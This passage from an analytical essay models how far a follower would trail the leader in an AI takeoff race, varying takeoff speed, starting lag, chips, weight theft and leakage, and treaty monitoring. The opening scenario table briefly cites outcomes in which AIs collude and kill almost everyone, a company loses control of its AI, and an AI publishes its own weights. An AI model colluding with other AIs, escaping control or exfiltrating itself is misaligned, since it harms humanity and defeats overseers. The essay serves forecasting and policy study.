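|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | DeepCent about 1 month behind, after stealing Agent-2 | About 9 months | Half of OpenBrain's chips | Stolen weights, and secrets until August | The AIs make a deal with each other and kill almost everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The same | About 13 months | Half of OpenBrain's chips, then a fifth | The same | The United States wins, and China's AI gets a share of space |
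| Dean, fast | Two American companies 2 months behind | About 7 months | China has fewer chips and lacks the training data | Code and algorithms, which China can't use in time | An American company wins, then loses control of its AI |
| Dean, slow | Competitors copy or rediscover the key method within months | 18 months by default, about 29 in the story | China overtakes in chips and has five times as many robots | Spies report the key method | China wins with a four-month lead |
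| Veld | Two American companies about 1 month behind; DeepCent over 6 months behind until it steals Agent-2 | A treaty stops research at the end of 2027 | Elaris is strong in chips; China has far fewer than the United States | Two thefts of weights, then Agent-4 publishes its own | The United States wins on Earth, and three AIs divide space |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China agree before either has a decisive lead | About a decade, ending in 2040 | Both keep their chips in inspected data centres | Each side can see what the other's chips are doing | Several supervised projects continue, and people hand control to AIs |

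## How far the conclusions move when the assumptions change

The baseline for these tests starts when the leader builds a superhuman AI researcher and the follower is two months behind. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates, the leader's progress multiplier at that point is 25 and the follower's is 9. The leader reaches superintelligence about 5.5 months later with a multiplier of 2,000. The follower then has a multiplier of 207 and is 1.1 steps behind, where a step is the distance from one of *AI 2027*'s four milestones to the next.

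Most of the variations below change one assumption at a time. Except where another source is cited, they are new calculations based on those medians, not published forecasts.

### A faster or slower takeoff

The AI Futures Project thought AI could plausibly progress up to about five times faster or slower than in its scenario, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. If each step takes a fifth as long and the multipliers at each milestone stay the same, the leader needs only about two months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. By then, a follower two months behind has only just built its own superhuman coder, with a multiplier of about 5, and is three steps behind.

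If each step takes five times as long, the leader needs about 27 months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. With the same two-month lag, the follower then has a multiplier of 813 when the leader has 2,000, and is less than half a step behind.

Measuring the gap in human-only years would give the opposite impression, with about 24 years in the fast takeoff and about 206 in the slow one. The second figure is larger because the slow takeoff needs more research, which is what makes it slow here. Steps are therefore the better unit for comparing takeoffs of different lengths.

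The time needed to develop each model gives some reason to doubt the fastest case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an infectious disease. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of models to the next. But an improvement has to reach the next model before it can speed up research, so development time limits the growth. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month development cycle, those effects can at most double every three months, however many researchers a company has.

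A two-month takeoff would probably need new models to be ready within days or weeks. The AI Futures Project's scenario partly allows for this, since OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, but training Agent-4 still takes about three weeks.

The simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* start when AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of ordinary AI progress would happen within a year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

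Better algorithms account for only half of ordinary progress, so three years of ordinary progress equal six years of software progress. A two-month lag therefore amounts to one year of software progress if three years of ordinary progress happen in one, and about 3.3 years if ten do. Without a major paradigm shift, the paper does not expect AI progress to average 30 times the usual speed over a year, which would limit the gap to roughly ten years. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress, so they aren't interchangeable with years of human-only research, which produce less and less as research gets harder.

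### How much research remains

The baseline assumes that human researchers would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this step runs from 2.3 to 380 years. At a multiplier of 25, a two-month lag equals 4.2 years of human-only research. That is more than the whole step at the low end of the interval and about 1% of it at the high end.

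With the same multipliers, the step would take 13 days at the low end and almost six years at the high end. When the leader finished it with a multiplier of 250, the follower's multiplier would be 11 at the low end and 200 at the high end, compared with 41 in the baseline. The final step to superintelligence is even less certain. Its interval runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years, which would take between a day and a half and nearly 1,700 years.

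Much of the disagreement is about one number, *r*, which is how many times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies an *r* of about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in later work. Putting other values into their formula, with the same multipliers, gives these results:

| Value of *r* | Human-only years for the step | Length of the step | Follower's multiplier when the leader reaches 250 |
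|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 3.6 months | 41 |
| 2.3 | 60 | 11 months | 96 |
| 1.2 | About 520 | A little over 8 years | 211 |

Davidson mainly measures progress by how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new system, which could be an enormous amount. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the top chess programs.

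Davidson doubles his estimate to account for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. The chess example shows that the correction could be large, but not how large it is for AI research, and there is little data on old algorithms trained with vastly more computing power.

A research note from METR (2026) reaches a similar view of what is least certain. Its writers worked with seven other economists on a set of simple models of AI speeding up AI research. The most uncertain relationship in those models is how much a more capable AI increases the rate of algorithmic progress. The note lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, chips and experiments, and AI skills that are useful only for research. Its writers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

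### A longer or shorter starting lead

If the follower starts one month behind instead of two, its multiplier is 430 when the leader reaches superintelligence. The multiplier is 40 if the follower starts four months behind and 8 if it starts eight months behind.

Most broad measurements from 2026 put Chinese models between four and eight months behind American ones. If the gap is four months, a Chinese project would already have an AI better than any human researcher when the leader finished. If it is eight months, the project would have a superhuman coder but would still depend on people to choose experiments. The measurements are too rough for a government to know which case would apply.

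### A slower follower

So far the follower has repeated the leader's path at the leader's speed. If it has fewer chips, its lag grows:

lag after *T* months = 2 + *T* × (1 − relative speed)

If the follower moves at half the leader's speed, it is 4.7 months behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Its multiplier is about 31, compared with 207 if it had kept pace. It needs another nine and a half months to build its own superintelligence, because it takes twice as long as the leader did to make those last 4.7 months of progress.

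Half speed may be too pessimistic for a project with half the leader's chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that such a project works at about 76% of the leader's speed. It would finish 3.3 months behind with a multiplier of 55. Even this moderate handicap cuts its multiplier by almost three-quarters, because the leader's multiplier rises steeply in the last few months.

In a takeoff five times slower, a half-speed follower ends up 15.7 months behind, more than three times its lag in the faster takeoff, and needs another 31 months to finish. But its multiplier is about 61 when the leader reaches superintelligence, twice what it was in the faster takeoff, so the gap between the two projects' multipliers is smaller.

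A slow takeoff also makes it easier for a better-equipped follower to overtake the leader. To erase a two-month lag in 5.5 months, the follower has to move about 36% faster than the leader did at the same level. If it has 27 months, it only has to move about 7% faster. China's growing chip supply can therefore decide the outcome in Dean's slow scenario but not in his fast one.

These results conflict with the common claim that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow, and ever faster. This claim is part of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest.

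The doctrine assumes that a project's rate of progress depends only on the ability of its AI. If so, the follower would stay two months behind, and the gap would narrow if research became difficult enough to slow the leader. A follower with more chips could also close the gap. The claim therefore also requires that the leader keeps accelerating and that nobody else can move faster.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) give a different reason to doubt the value of extra chips in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They argue that additional computing power improves models less and less, so models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best ones. The argument covers models trained to predict the next token from a fixed kind of data. It gives some reason to expect two projects' models to become closer in performance, but a follower with a model almost as good as the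 leader's could still lack the chips to do research as fast.

### How much leakage would hold the lag at two months

A follower working at half speed can stay two months behind only if leaks supply the other half of its progress. When the leader's multiplier was 25, it made about two human-only years of progress a month, so when the follower reaches that level, leaks have to supply about one human-only year of progress a month. By the time the follower's multiplier reaches 250, leaks have to supply about ten human-only years a month.

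A spy who passes on one useful idea a month would therefore soon fall short, unless each idea was worth far more than the last. Each could be, since a month of the leader's research also contains more discoveries than before. But the follower would have to understand and use those discoveries ten times as fast.

Stealing model weights could keep the follower close to the leader with fewer leaks. If the follower can use a stolen model when it is one month old, each theft cuts its lag to one month. At half the leader's speed, the follower then takes two months to fall two months behind again. Three successful thefts, one at the start and one every two months after that, would keep it within two months of the leader until superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence expects to get away with only one theft.

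A follower could also benefit without stealing anything if the leader sold access to its best AI. Whitfill, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of OpenAI using each GPT model to build the next. A rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, and might take the lead.

Suppose that, in the baseline, the follower has as many chips as the leader and can always use the leader's newest AI for its research. Both projects then make the same progress each month, so the gap stays at about 2.4 human-only years. With a multiplier of 2,000, the leader makes that much progress in about half a day, so the follower's lag shrinks from two months to about half a day without it stealing any files.

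People who replied to Whitfill expected the leader to prevent this by keeping its best models private or limiting how much outsiders could use them. If the leader waited fifteen weeks before releasing each model, the newest public one would have a multiplier of about 51 when the leader reached superintelligence. That would still be higher than the 31 of the half-speed follower's own AI, but far below the leader's 2,000.

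The baseline also assumes that leaks never help the leader. Burtsev shows why this could be wrong. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, so neither can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the number for the pair is 1.1, and their combined progress accelerates. Stopping all leaks would then slow both companies, including the leader. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much real companies gain from each other's improvements.

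### A simulated race with leaks

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates two countries during a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The leader starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering (0 on Gan's scale) and finishes with one that surpasses human scientists in every field (1). The follower starts six months behind.

Each month the follower makes some progress through its own research, and leaks close about a tenth of the remaining capability gap. At the start, leaks supply 81% of the follower's progress. That share comes from settings Gan chose, not from measurement. He chose them to reproduce two estimates from the AI Futures Project: the six-month lag and the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

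The follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice the original lag. It slows down as it gets closer because there is less left to copy. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

Without a pause, Gan's equations give a result much like the baseline's. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is still about five months behind but has only reached about 0.35. With no leaks, the follower would be about 19 months behind and would not yet have reached 0. Leakage matters this much because the follower's own research starts at less than a fifth of the speed the leader had at the same level.

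Gan examines an agreement in which both countries stop improving their AI. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so either country could restart in secret and advance faster than before. After two years, the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.7, although the capability gap hasn't changed. Each country therefore needs more monitoring, because it would have less time to respond to a secret restart.

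In the main example, after about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still short of the five-year pause proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These times depend on assumptions about how much each country gains from cooperating, so they are more useful for showing that cheaper monitoring prolongs an agreement than for predicting when one would fail.

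### What the baseline leaves out

The baseline includes no new chips, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles research speed. If two projects always had equal numbers of chips, a follower two months behind would reach each level with more chips than the leader had at that level. With this growth, its lag would shrink to about 1.4 months in the baseline takeoff and 0.4 months in the slow one.

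New chips also help a follower with a permanent handicap, such as one that would do research half as fast as the leader if both had the same AI on the same date. With chips growing at Gan's rate, this follower would end the slow takeoff about 9.4 months behind, compared with 15.7 months without new chips. Leaving out new chips therefore matters much more in a long takeoff than in a short one.

Sabotage and mergers change the labs' relative speed partway through a takeoff. If cyberattacks slowed an otherwise equal follower by 25% throughout the baseline, it would finish about 3.4 months behind. If it instead doubled its chips through a merger, it would be about 32% faster under Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula. That would almost eliminate its two-month lag, if the merger happened at the start and didn't disrupt its research.

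The baseline also has no ceiling on progress. A low ceiling would keep the gap small. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Epoch AI's *GATE* model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level by default, while Davidson's default cap is a trillion times. They consider 10,000 far too low but say they are very uncertain where the multiplier would stop rising.

Finally, the calculation doesn't cover how better AI turns into power. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) addresses the economic part of that question. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies over 20 years. The leader had an advantage in technology, AI use and hardware for 3 to 24 months, and the simulations tracked whether the gap closed or grew by itself after that advantage faded.

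Extending the leader's lead time from 3 months to 24 raised the share of simulations in which its income reached 100 times the follower's. Where investment adjusted quickly, that share rose from 46% to 62%. The share in which the two economies tended back towards equality stayed at around 20%.

In 96% of the simulations that reached a hundredfold income gap, the technology gap was self-reinforcing, meaning that it grew faster as it got larger. This figure partly reflects the values Sytsma chose to test, since about five-eighths of them made the technology gap self-reinforcing. The rates within each group give a fairer comparison: about 78% of the simulations with a self-reinforcing technology gap reached a hundredfold income gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

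The self-reinforcing cases were also harder to stop. Sytsma tested strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when its income was five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of the self-reinforcing cases, compared with 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing technology gap.

Sytsma models a head start as a temporary advantage, not as a time lag between two AI projects. The simulations also assume that AI can fully replace human workers and never escapes control. Even so, when the technology gap was self-reinforcing, a hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average to appear. A leader could reach superintelligence within months and still need years to become that much richer than its rival, and the follower could finish its own takeoff in that time.

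### The assumptions ranked

Every result in this table, including those for the slower and faster versions, is for the moment when the leader reaches superintelligence with a multiplier of 2,000.

| Change to the baseline | Time lag | Follower's multiplier | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 207 | 1.1 |
| Takeoff five times faster | 2 months | 5 | 3.0 |
| Takeoff five times slower | 2 months | 813 | 0.4 |
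| Follower starts one month behind | 1 month | 430 | 0.7 |
| Follower starts six months behind | 6 months | 17 | 2.2 |
| Follower moves at 76% speed | 3.3 months | 55 | 1.7 |
| Follower moves at half speed | 4.7 months | 31 | 1.9 |
| Half speed and a takeoff five times slower | 15.7 months | 61 | 1.6 |
| Follower has equal chips and uses the leader's newest AI | Half a day | About 1,900 | Less than 0.1 |

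Changing the speed of takeoff has the largest effect, moving the follower from less than half a step behind to three full steps behind. Takeoff speed is also the assumption with the weakest evidence. The fivefold range is narrow compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's uncertainty about how much research each step needs.

Leakage comes second because its effect depends heavily on what leaks. Continuous access to the leader's best AI could close almost the whole gap for a follower with enough chips, while a slow theft might not help at all. The leader can partly control leakage, unlike the difficulty of research.

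In the baseline, the starting lag ranks third and the follower's speed fourth, but a longer takeoff reverses their order. Starting six months behind instead of two adds four months to the final lag, however long the takeoff lasts. Moving at half speed adds half the length of the takeoff, so it has the larger effect if the leader takes more than eight months to get from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. In the takeoff that is five times slower, a follower that starts six months behind and moves at full speed finishes 0.8 of a step behind, while one that starts two months behind and moves at half speed finishes twice as far behind.
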